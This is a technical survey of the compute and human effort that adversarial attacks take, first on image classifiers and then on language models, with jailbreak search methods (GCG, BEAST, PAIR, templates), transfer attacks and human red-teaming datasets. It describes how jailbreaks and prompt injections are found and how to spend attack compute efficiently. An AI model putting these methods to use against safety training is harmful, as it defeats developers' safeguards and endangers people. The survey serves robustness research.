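Two networks on the leaderboard share the WideResNet-28-10 design but were trained differently. One had standard training and classifies 94.78% of ordinary images correctly, but AutoAttack fools it on all of them. The other, by Carmon and colleagues, had adversarial training with extra photographs. It classifies 89.69% of ordinary images correctly and 59.53% under AutoAttack.

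On the robust network, the 100-step cross-entropy attack fooled 2,795 of the 8,969 images it had classified correctly. This takes at most 1.8 million forward passes, or about 640 per adversarial example, which is less than a fiftieth of a second of GPU time. If the same attack fools the ordinary network every time, it needs at most 200 passes per example. The robust network requires roughly three times as many because more than two thirds of the attempts fail.

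The other three attacks found only 221 more adversarial examples. Even if the attacker drops each image once an attack succeeds, these three attacks can take about 52 million passes, or more than 230,000 for each additional example. Nearly all of these passes are on images where no attack succeeds. Someone building a dataset would do better to stop after the first attack and move on to new photographs. At the same success rate, 10,000 adversarial examples against the robust network would take about 36,000 photographs and less than three minutes of GPU time.

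More computing per image doesn't find many more adversarial examples either. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under 40-step PGD tends to be only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, which can take a hundred times as much computing. For one large network on the leaderboard, adding another attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Heuristics came close to the exact distances in UG100, which suggests that few of the images on which these attacks fail have adversarial examples within the radius, but the networks in UG100 were far smaller.

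### Attacks that only submit queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute gradients directly, but can use Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that reduce the correct label's lead. It fooled Carmon and colleagues' network on 2,306 images, about four fifths as many as the 100-step gradient attack. It also spent 33 million queries on the 6,663 images where it failed, which is more than 14,000 queries for each adversarial example it found. On a GPU, that many queries take only about a third of a second per example. But an attacker who can send only ten queries a second to somebody else's system would need more than five weeks to make all 33 million.

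Gradients aren't always an advantage. On eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did better than all three gradient attacks, and on the ninth it tied. On one of the eight, the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 90.57% and Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. Gradients can therefore mislead an attacker to some degree even on a robust network.

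If the system returns only a label and no scores, the attacker has even less information. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, ran a label-only attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and needed 744 queries on average, compared with 65 for an iterated gradient attack. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the averages were 451 and 4. The comparison is rough because the gradient attack stops as soon as the label changes, whereas the label-only attack stops when the altered image is close enough to the original.

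### Effort as a measure of robustness

Zhao and colleagues detected adversarial examples by counting the steps an attack needs to change an image's label. Most attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a new attack on the resulting image should need only a few steps to change its label again. An ordinary image usually lies further from the boundary and should need more.

They first compared attack effort with a separate estimate of each image's distance to its nearest adversarial example. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack tended to take longer when the estimated distance was larger. Estimating the distance took 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 per CIFAR-10 image on an older graphics card, so counting attack steps is a much faster substitute.

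On MNIST, the iterated gradient attack took 148 queries on average for ordinary images and 16 for adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 65 and 14. A detector that rejected every CIFAR-10 input whose label changed within about 35 steps caught 93% of the adversarial examples, but could also reject up to a quarter of the ordinary images.

To get past the detector, an attacker can push an image further beyond the boundary. When Zhao and colleagues did this on MNIST in five equal stages, the average number of steps needed to change the label again rose almost linearly, from 1 to 10, 20, 31 and 43. The Euclidean size of the change rose from 1.71 to 2.53. With a fixed step length, doubling the distance to the boundary roughly doubles the number of steps. As long as the gradient keeps pointing towards the boundary, moving the boundary further away therefore increases the number of steps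 gradually, with no sign of the exponential growth in the hardness proofs.

The evidence that the detector is secure is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested it against these more confident adversarial examples and reported that attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time when the detector was combined with other defences. They dismissed an attack that directly optimises the number of steps because this number has no gradient. But attackers have beaten other defences that lack usable gradients, including MeanSparse, by substituting a smooth approximation.

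### What adversarial training costs

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps adds $k$ more of each, so it requires about $k+1$ times as much computation, or 11 times as much for the usual ten steps.

A closer count comes out slightly lower. In ordinary training, the backward pass computes slopes for the weights as well, and costs about two forward passes. An attack step needs slopes only for the pixels, and so costs two forward passes in total instead of three. The ratio is therefore

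$$\frac{2k + 3}{3},$$

which is 7.7 for ten steps. The training method that Bartoldson and colleagues use, called TRADES, also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked image. This brings the total to 27 forward passes for each image, nine times as many as ordinary training.

Adversarial training takes less computation if only some of the images are attacked. Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, used quick random changes to find the images whose predicted labels changed easily, about 30–40% of the training set. They attacked only those images, and only in every third training step. On CIFAR-10, this cut the training time with one-step attacks from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, and accuracy under attack fell from 86.1% to 85.5%. However, the attack radius was only 4/255 and they did not report results for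 AutoAttack, so the saving may not carry over to models that withstand stronger attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust network on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million synthetic images, and used ten PGD steps to make a new adversarial version of each sample. Training took more than $10^{21}$ FLOPs, or at least 650 GPU-hours at the rate used above. That is enough compute for almost 150 full AutoAttack runs against WideResNet-70-16 on the test set.

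### How far more computing goes

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a power law to the best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of training compute:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 70% to 71.6%. Going from 70% to 77% would take about 14,000 times the compute. These extrapolations are very uncertain because the published exponent has one significant digit. If the unrounded value were 0.015, the compute needed would be about 600 times as much, and if it were 0.005, almost 200 million times. The formula must also fail at some point because it allows accuracy to exceed 100%.

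In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a law with a limit. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the loss under attack is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\alpha$ is no longer a step size). $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. The fit implies that accuracy levels off at around 90%, and that getting close to this limit would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, hundreds of millions of times as much as their best network took.

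The law also implied that earlier developers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same compute, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. Both studies describe particular training methods on one dataset of small images, and a better method could change the curve.

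The CIFAR-10 leaderboard, as it stood in April 2026, shows both the progress and how much it has slowed.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
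| MeanSparse on the leading network (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, leading network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Classifiers are less robust when there are more labels to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the top model on RobustBench has only 42.66% accuracy under attack at the same radius.

### Adversarial images that fool people

All these figures depend on the assumption that an attack within the permitted radius leaves the correct label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it got wrong without any attack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the altered versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high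 confidence. They found 727 of the images (28%) invalid.

Some of the invalid images no longer showed anything clear, but for 39% of all the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it.

An ordinary network often changes its label in response to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such patterns, so an attacker has to change features that people also use. Zhao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network protected by their detector. To make it label an airplane as a cat, they had to change the image so much that the outline of a cat became visible.

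If the people had labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would have been 90.46%, close to the limit that the scaling law predicts. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's rises to 96.46%. The study is small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they are hard to recognise even before an attack. The attacks targeted the network, so the results don't show how well people would label images designed to fool people.

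Anyone building a dataset therefore needs people to check the images, because a small radius no longer guarantees the label. If three people each spend five seconds on an image (an invented figure) and 72% of the images are valid, each valid example takes about 21 seconds of human time. A 100-step attack on a network of about this size and robustness takes about a fifth of a second of GPU time per success, so the search is now a tiny part of the total time.

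In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during adversarial training can also produce invalid images. The network may then learn to call an image a horse, for example, when people would call it something else.

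## Computer search for inputs that break language models

An attack on an image can change every pixel by a tiny amount, and the gradient often predicts the effect of such small changes well. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap one whole token for another. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising swaps, but has to run the model on each one to find out whether it works.

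An attacker tries to make a text classifier, such as a spam filter, assign a wrong label, as with an image classifier. With a chatbot, the usual goal is a jailbreak, an input that makes the chatbot comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually not confined to a perturbation ball and may add a fixed number of tokens or rewrite the text freely.

### Why each swap needs a trial

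To get a slope for a swap, one can write a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. A backward pass then gives a slope $g_v$ for every vocabulary entry $v$ at every position. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx g_b - g_a .$$

For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass is enough to estimate how each of the million possible swaps would change the loss. But the estimate assumes the slope stays the same from the old token to the new one. Suppose the loss changes by $-t + 3t^2$ as $t$ goes from 0 (the old token) to 1 (the new one). The slope at the start is −1, so the estimated change is −1, but the swap raises the loss by 2. A change to a pixel could stop at $t = 0.01$, where the estimate is off by only 3%.

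The best-known method that uses these slopes is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published by Zou and colleagues in 2023. In the version that Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use in *Risk Under Pressure*, each step shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, tries 128 swaps chosen at random from these shortlists, and keeps the best one. They count each step as 131 forward passes, 128 for the trials and three for the gradient. By comparison, a step of an image attack takes about two forward passes.

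Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{94}$ different strings, so exhaustive search is infeasible, and GCG is only a heuristic.

Other attacks don't use gradients. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compares GCG with two of them, random search and BEAST. Random search adds ten random tokens, checks the result and starts again with ten new ones. BEAST builds a string one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions so far and trying seven continuations of each. On three of the paper's tasks, GCG ran 10 steps of 128 trials, random search ran 1,280 trials and BEAST ran 25 steps of 49 trials. Each attack therefore tried between 1,200 and 1,300 candidates per input, and the attacks differed mainly in how they chose those candidates.

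Two other kinds of attack produce mostly readable text. Template attacks disguise a request using one of several standard templates. Rewriting attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request based on the target's reply. Both need only the target's replies, so they also work on models whose weights are secret.

### Success grows smoothly with attack compute

Howe and colleagues studied ten Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and all learned from the same 300 billion tokens. They also tested the newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the Pythia models to do six classification tasks:

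- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- saying which of two words is longer

The Qwen2.5 models did the first four tasks, and the researchers also tested whether the chatbot versions refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is calculated only on inputs that a model handled correctly before the attack. The added tokens can't change the right answer in two of the tasks, and the researchers checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

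Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chatbots refused more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the chatbots' safety training.

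Attack compute had a much more regular effect. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent per input, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $c$ and $a$ depend on the model and the task. The left side is the odds of success. With $a = 1$, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, so a success rate of 1% rises to 9%, then to 50% and then to 91% with each further factor of ten. With $a = 0.5$, going from 1% to 50% takes about 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times.

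A larger model can therefore be harder to attack because it has a smaller $c$ or a smaller $a$. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* plots a straight-line fit of $a$ against model size for each task. The table gives the fits for GCG on Pythia, with compute measured as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute.

| Task | Change in $a$ per tenfold increase in model size | Share of variation the fit explains |
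|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 78% |
| More helpful conversation | −0.33 | 80% |
| More harmless conversation | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
| Matching passwords | −0.02 | 0% |
| Word length | +0.07 | 2% |

Only the first two trends are clear. The direction of the trend can also depend on the attack, since BEAST on spam gained more from extra compute against larger models in both model families.

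The exponent $a$ also determines how someone who wants many adversarial examples should spend a fixed amount of compute. If every attack runs for its full budget, the number of successes per unit of compute is $\rho/\kappa$, which is highest where $a(1-\rho) = 1$, or

$$\rho = 1 - \frac1a .$$

The best plan is to attack each input until half of the attacks succeed if $a = 2$, or until 20% succeed if $a = 1.25$. If $a$ is 1 or less, it is best to put as little effort as possible into each input and move on to the next.

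### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples. In each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. As the model improved, they increased the attack from 8 to 64 steps of GCG. Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they needed more compute because every pass through a larger model takes more computation.

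To compare the two sides, they calculated how much attack compute $A$ it takes to keep the success rate at a fixed low level, such as 2%, after the defender has spent compute $D$ on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope $s$ of this curve is the exponent in

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

When a defender spends ten times as much, the attacker must also spend ten times as much to succeed equally often if $s = 1$, but only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as much if $s = 0.5$. If the slope is below 1, the attacker can therefore maintain the same success rate while increasing spending by a smaller factor than the defender.

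The paper plots these curves but doesn't give their slopes as numbers. It describes the slopes as below 1 for every model size on the spam task, though its more detailed discussion calls the smaller models' slopes there roughly 1. On film reviews, the slopes are below 1. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a 2024 talk on the project's earlier results, Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper, described the relationship as proportional, with twice the adversarial training forcing the attacker to put in twice the effort.

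According to the paper, larger models could reverse the attacker's advantage because their curves lie higher and further to the left. They learn more from the first round of adversarial training, so attacking them takes more compute, even as a fraction of pretraining compute. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it.

This argument depends on the height of the curves, because their slopes don't improve with model size. The slopes hardly change on film reviews and may fall on spam. A developer who keeps adding adversarial training to the same model would therefore fall further behind attackers, and would have to keep building larger models to gain on them. The largest model in these curves has 6.7 billion parameters, so the prediction for very large models extrapolates far beyond the data.

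Gleave also pointed out that the defender uses orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. But the defender uses it only once, while the attacker needs more for every input. For example, using round numbers of the size in the spam plots, suppose a defence takes a thousandth of pretraining compute, and each attack attempt takes a ten-millionth and works 2% of the time. Each success then takes 50 attempts on average, so a dataset of 200 successes takes as much compute as the entire defence.

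For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, each success takes about $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, or almost two and a half minutes at the GPU rate used for image attacks. Ten thousand successes would take about 400 GPU-hours, compared with less than three minutes for the robust CIFAR-10 classifier. These values are only illustrative, and a longer attack on each input might reduce the compute per success.

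Adversarial training also protects better against some attacks than others. Models trained against 64 steps of GCG also became more robust to 128 steps, but training against random tokens gave little protection from GCG. When Howe and colleagues put the adversarial tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models still benefited from their training, but some of the smallest stopped improving or got worse.

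Howe and colleagues tested whether a defender could catch the added tokens, which often look like gibberish, by filtering out improbable text. In the 21 texts they tested, all altered by BEAST, the most improbable stretch had become more improbable in only two. Ordinary texts also varied so much that any cutoff would have misclassified many.

### Compute to 50% risk

Researchers usually report how often a jailbreak succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, even though one attempt can take far more compute than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead add up the FLOPs used to run the target model, compute gradients, run any model that rewrites the request, and run the judge that decides whether the target has complied. Their measure, "compute to 50% risk", is the average compute per request at which at least half of the requests have succeeded.

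They tested the rewriting attack PAIR, GCG and a set of eight templates on 200 harmful requests, with ten random seeds per test and at most ten steps per attack. The table gives the compute, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | Gradient attack (GCG) | Rewriting (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
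| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
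| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

At the GPU rate used above, even 400 TFLOPs take only about one second, but the actual runs were much slower. For 200 requests on one graphics card, GCG took 3 to 10 hours, or roughly one to three minutes per request, and the other two attacks took half an hour to an hour. FLOPs are useful for comparing attacks, but they greatly understate the time an attacker needs on real hardware.

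The gradient attack needs 20 times as much compute on the 7B Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, while the template attack needs only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. However, their totals include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the same compute whatever the target's size.

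The table allows a rough estimate of the judge's share of the compute. Templates used 8.2 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 9.2 on the Tulu 3 model before fine-tuning, which is 16 times as large. If both models usually complied on the first try, the judge accounts for about 8.1 TFLOPs of each figure. (The paper's text lengths, stated in tokens, imply about 30 TFLOPs per check, but the totals make sense if the lengths are in characters.) One try on the 7B model would then take about 9 TFLOPs, so templates needed two or three tries on average. By the same method, the gradient attack needed about two steps on the smallest model and seven on the 7B model.

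Without the judge, each try against a target 15 times as large would take about 15 times as much compute. With the extra tries included, total compute would rise roughly 60-fold for the gradient attack and almost 40-fold for templates. Size still increases the number of tries more for the gradient attack, but most of the gap between 20-fold and 2.8-fold comes from the fixed amount of compute the judge uses. An attacker who uses someone else's chatbot doesn't pay for the target's compute, so the number of tries matters more to them.

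"Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 steps, and with that many, some of these entries might reach the 50% threshold. The threshold also exaggerates small differences, since a success rate of 52% produces a figure while one of 48% is listed as "not reached".

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes also affect these figures. The rankings were, however, very similar on a second benchmark of 100 requests.

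### When further training makes attacks cheaper

The Tulu 3 models come from successive stages in the training of one chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, made it much harder to attack. Its developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and after that rewarded it for answers that a program could verify as correct. Over these two stages, the success rate of templates rose from 50% to 90%, and the success rates of both other attacks rose above 50%.

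Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial requests, and that rewarding only correct answers made careful refusals less important. They didn't test either explanation. Developers usually release the final model, which was easier to attack than an earlier version.

One of the two Qwen3 models had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. This training made the rewriting attack harder and the template attack slightly harder, but it raised the success rate of GCG, the gradient attack, from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the training used adversarial requests in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strange strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

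The compute needed also varied by topic: with templates, getting the safety-trained model to comply took about five times as much for requests about harassment as for requests about cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks gained more success per FLOP on the safety-trained model than on the original. An average across topics can therefore hide the ones where attacking a model takes the least compute.

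An attacker can also search on a small model and reuse the results on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the 0.5B model and gave the resulting strings to Qwen3 8B, which complied with 15% of the requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first steps and then levelled off, so more compute on the small model would probably not have helped much, though 15% may be enough for someone building a dataset.

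Testing against a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past them more than 90% of the time. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their own attacks to each model's defences, so a determined attacker's costs may be lower than those they report.

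### More reasoning at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether writing more makes two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks or warn the models about them.

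Many of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker tried to make the model give a specific answer, such as 42 or the correct result plus one. In another, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions. On these tasks, more reasoning by the model generally lowered the attacker's success rate, often to nearly zero, and attackers needed longer prompts or more attempts to succeed as often as before.

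The researchers also tried an attack that avoids the problem of discrete tokens. With access to the model's internals, they directly optimised the vectors that represent tokens, without requiring them to match any real token. The gradient can then guide small steps, as it does for pixels. More reasoning also made this attack less successful.

In some tests, attacks at first became more successful as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues explain that a model may need a minimum amount of computing to follow the attacker's instructions. They also found that an attacker can try to remove the protection that reasoning provides by making the model reason less.

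For requests for harmful information, however, more reasoning didn't reliably lower the attacker's success rate. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule but can't settle what an unclear one forbids, and the attacker, itself a language model, often found a wording for which answering wasn't clearly against the rules. Even people disagreed about whether some of the answers broke the rules.

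*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) later found further limits in smaller open-source reasoning models. More reasoning helped them resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and attempts to extract secret information. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it made the models less robust. This is plausible for secrets, since a longer text has more places where one could appear. Some attacks on the reasoning worked even when it was hidden.

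Extra reasoning may also help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared models that process both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. More computing at answer time greatly improved robustness in the models that were already fairly robust, and helped the others less. Differences in model size didn't explain this. The paper hypothesizes that extra computing helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and that adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar.

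Adversarial training requires extra compute once, whereas extra reasoning requires it on every request, including harmless ones. Extra reasoning also usually improves answers to ordinary questions, while many other defences make them worse. If a model writes ten times as much before answering, generating each reply takes roughly ten times the compute, so an attacker running the model on their own hardware needs more compute for every attempt, even if the success rate stays the same.

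## People searching by hand: datasets and expert testing

Automatic attacks on text try token swaps, templates or rewordings, but a person can look for any kind of failure, such as an idiom the model doesn't know or an insult without a rude word in it. People also usually notice if a change has altered the correct answer. Searching by hand is slow, taking from a few minutes per example in crowdsourced datasets to hours of expert work against the best-defended chatbots. Several research teams recorded the effort needed to find examples as they made their models more robust.

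### Three rounds against an improving model

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text makes a sentence true, makes it false or leaves the question open. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write sentences that a model would get wrong. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a sentence to fit the label, and immediately saw how the model had labelled it. If the model was right, the worker tried again with the same passage, up to a limit. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it as an open question.

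Two other people checked each sentence that had fooled the model, and if they disagreed, a third person decided. A sentence is a verified example if the checkers confirmed its label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again.

| Round and texts | Limit on tries | Fooled the model | Fooled it and passed the check | Mean tries | Mean time | Hours per 1,000 examples |
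|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Wikipedia | 5 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s | 55 |
| 2, Wikipedia | 10 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s | 99 |
| 3, all sources | 10 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s | 79 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 10 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s | 94 |

From round one to round two, the mean time rose by 78% because the workers needed more tries. The mean time divided by the number of tries fell from 59 seconds in round one to 56 in round two and 44 in round three.

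The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent successes in round one and 49% in round two. This share is $q$ in the cost formula for an accepted example, and it tends to fall as real failures become rarer.

Nie and colleagues present their times as seconds per verified example, but the figures may be too low. Writers produced about 169,000 sentences over the three rounds, which took some 2,300 hours at roughly 50 seconds each. Only about 16,000 of these were verified examples, so each one took almost nine minutes, compared with a published average of 283 seconds (4.7 minutes). The gap mostly disappears if the published times cover the work until the model makes a mistake, whether or not the checkers later accept the sentence. In that case, a verified example took 5.4 minutes in round one and 12.2 in round two, not counting the checkers' time.

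### Why round two took longer

Three things changed between the first two rounds: the limit on tries, the type of model and its training data.

Workers allowed ten tries instead of five spend longer on passages where the model hardly ever fails, which raises the average even if the model stays the same. The median is less sensitive to the limit. The median number of tries doubled from two to four, and a limit of five would not have changed a median of four, provided the count includes passages on which the worker gave up. The median time rose by 51%, from 125 to 189 seconds, so the higher limit probably explains only part of the 78% rise in the mean.

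Round one used BERT, a language model from 2018. Rounds two and three used a group of stronger models called RoBERTa, and the system picked one at random for each try. A RoBERTa model without adversarial training got 48% of the round-one test sentences right, although all of them had fooled BERT. Adding ordinary examples from a fact-checking dataset to its training data raised this to 54%, and adding the round-one training data raised it to 69%. So the change of model accounts for most of the improvement on these sentences, partly because any other model makes somewhat different mistakes.

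The fairest test of adversarial training compares round two with the Wikipedia part of round three. Both had the same limit on tries, type of model and source of texts. The main difference was that the round-three model was also trained on about 45,000 examples from round two. The verified error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. However, each try took less time, so the mean time fell slightly, from 355 to 337 seconds, and the median stayed at about 190.

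The workers may have improved with practice, or the pay may have motivated them. Nie and colleagues raised payments as the rounds became harder, so each example may have cost more even though it took no longer to write.

The other texts in round three came from news, fiction, debate and court transcripts, and how-to articles. Including them lowered the mean time to 284 seconds and raised the verified error rate to 8.6%, so some of the robustness the model had gained on Wikipedia passages didn't carry over to other kinds of text.

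The workers also changed their approach. In samples of 500 verified examples from each round, 38% of the round-one sentences depended on numbers, for example on working out someone's age from two dates. By round three this share fell to 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), and wordplay and unusual vocabulary became more common.

### Fixing the other conditions

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers try to write offensive messages that a BERT-based classifier would pass as safe. Workers could win up to five points, with two tries for each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier, keeping the same type of model and using 800 of the new messages for training.

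The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18%, so a success took an average of 1.3, 3.2 and 5.5 messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past the original classifier as well as the newest one. This extra requirement made almost no difference, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

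Effort rose fourfold after 1,600 training messages, a much steeper rise than any in Adversarial NLI. Part of the rise may come from the classifier flagging more messages in general, since a classifier that flagged everything would be impossible to fool. On a standard test set of Wikipedia comments, 85% of the original classifier's flags were correct, compared with 73% for the classifier that workers attacked in the third round.

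Dinan and colleagues then let workers attack the classifier from a new direction. Instead of writing a message on its own, workers continued a conversation between two people. In one example, someone mentions working at a gas station, and the other person replies that they need to follow their dream of not working in one. The reply is offensive only because of what came before it. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though the classifier had by then had three rounds of adversarial training. (The paper also reports that 77% of these messages got through, which would imply a score of about 4.7. The two figures don't fit together, but both are much higher than in the third round.)

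A fall in the success rate could also mean that workers get tired or that less skilled ones join. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations with a control group. The researchers used the NLI task with ten fixed passages and two labels, and ran 20 rounds of 550 sentences each under three conditions. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The groups worked in parallel at the same time of day.

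The success rate against the unchanging model stayed roughly level for all 20 rounds, while the rate against the retrained model fell. Changes in the workforce would have affected both rates, so the retraining must have caused most of the fall.

Examples that workers wrote to fool a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because both writing and checking them took longer. Sentences written to fool the retrained model were longer, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1, and the checks removed 37% of them compared with 30%.

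Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how many examples a developer can afford. For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the more accurate model, but their benefit then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the retrained model got 84.4% of an expert-written test right and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. People got 93.2% right. But this took almost 700 verified examples per passage, and all the models did about equally well on test sets with other passages. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what it would cost to make a model equally robust on any text.

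### Redwood's injury filter

The clearest measurements of human search time come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a system that continues a story by one sentence, with a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. An adversarial example is a continuation with an injury that the classifier lets through.

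The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets. The final classifier's training set was the same size, but about 18,900 of the snippets were replaced with ones from three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote 1,492 of these by hand and rewrote 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The other 12,514 were paraphrases generated by the language model GPT-3.

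Contractors then attacked both classifiers. The table gives the average time per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier and method | Minutes per example | 95% interval | Hours per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with tool | 13 | 12–14 | 217 |
| Baseline, without tool | 20 | 16–24 | 333 |
| Final, with tool | 26 | 24–29 | 433 |
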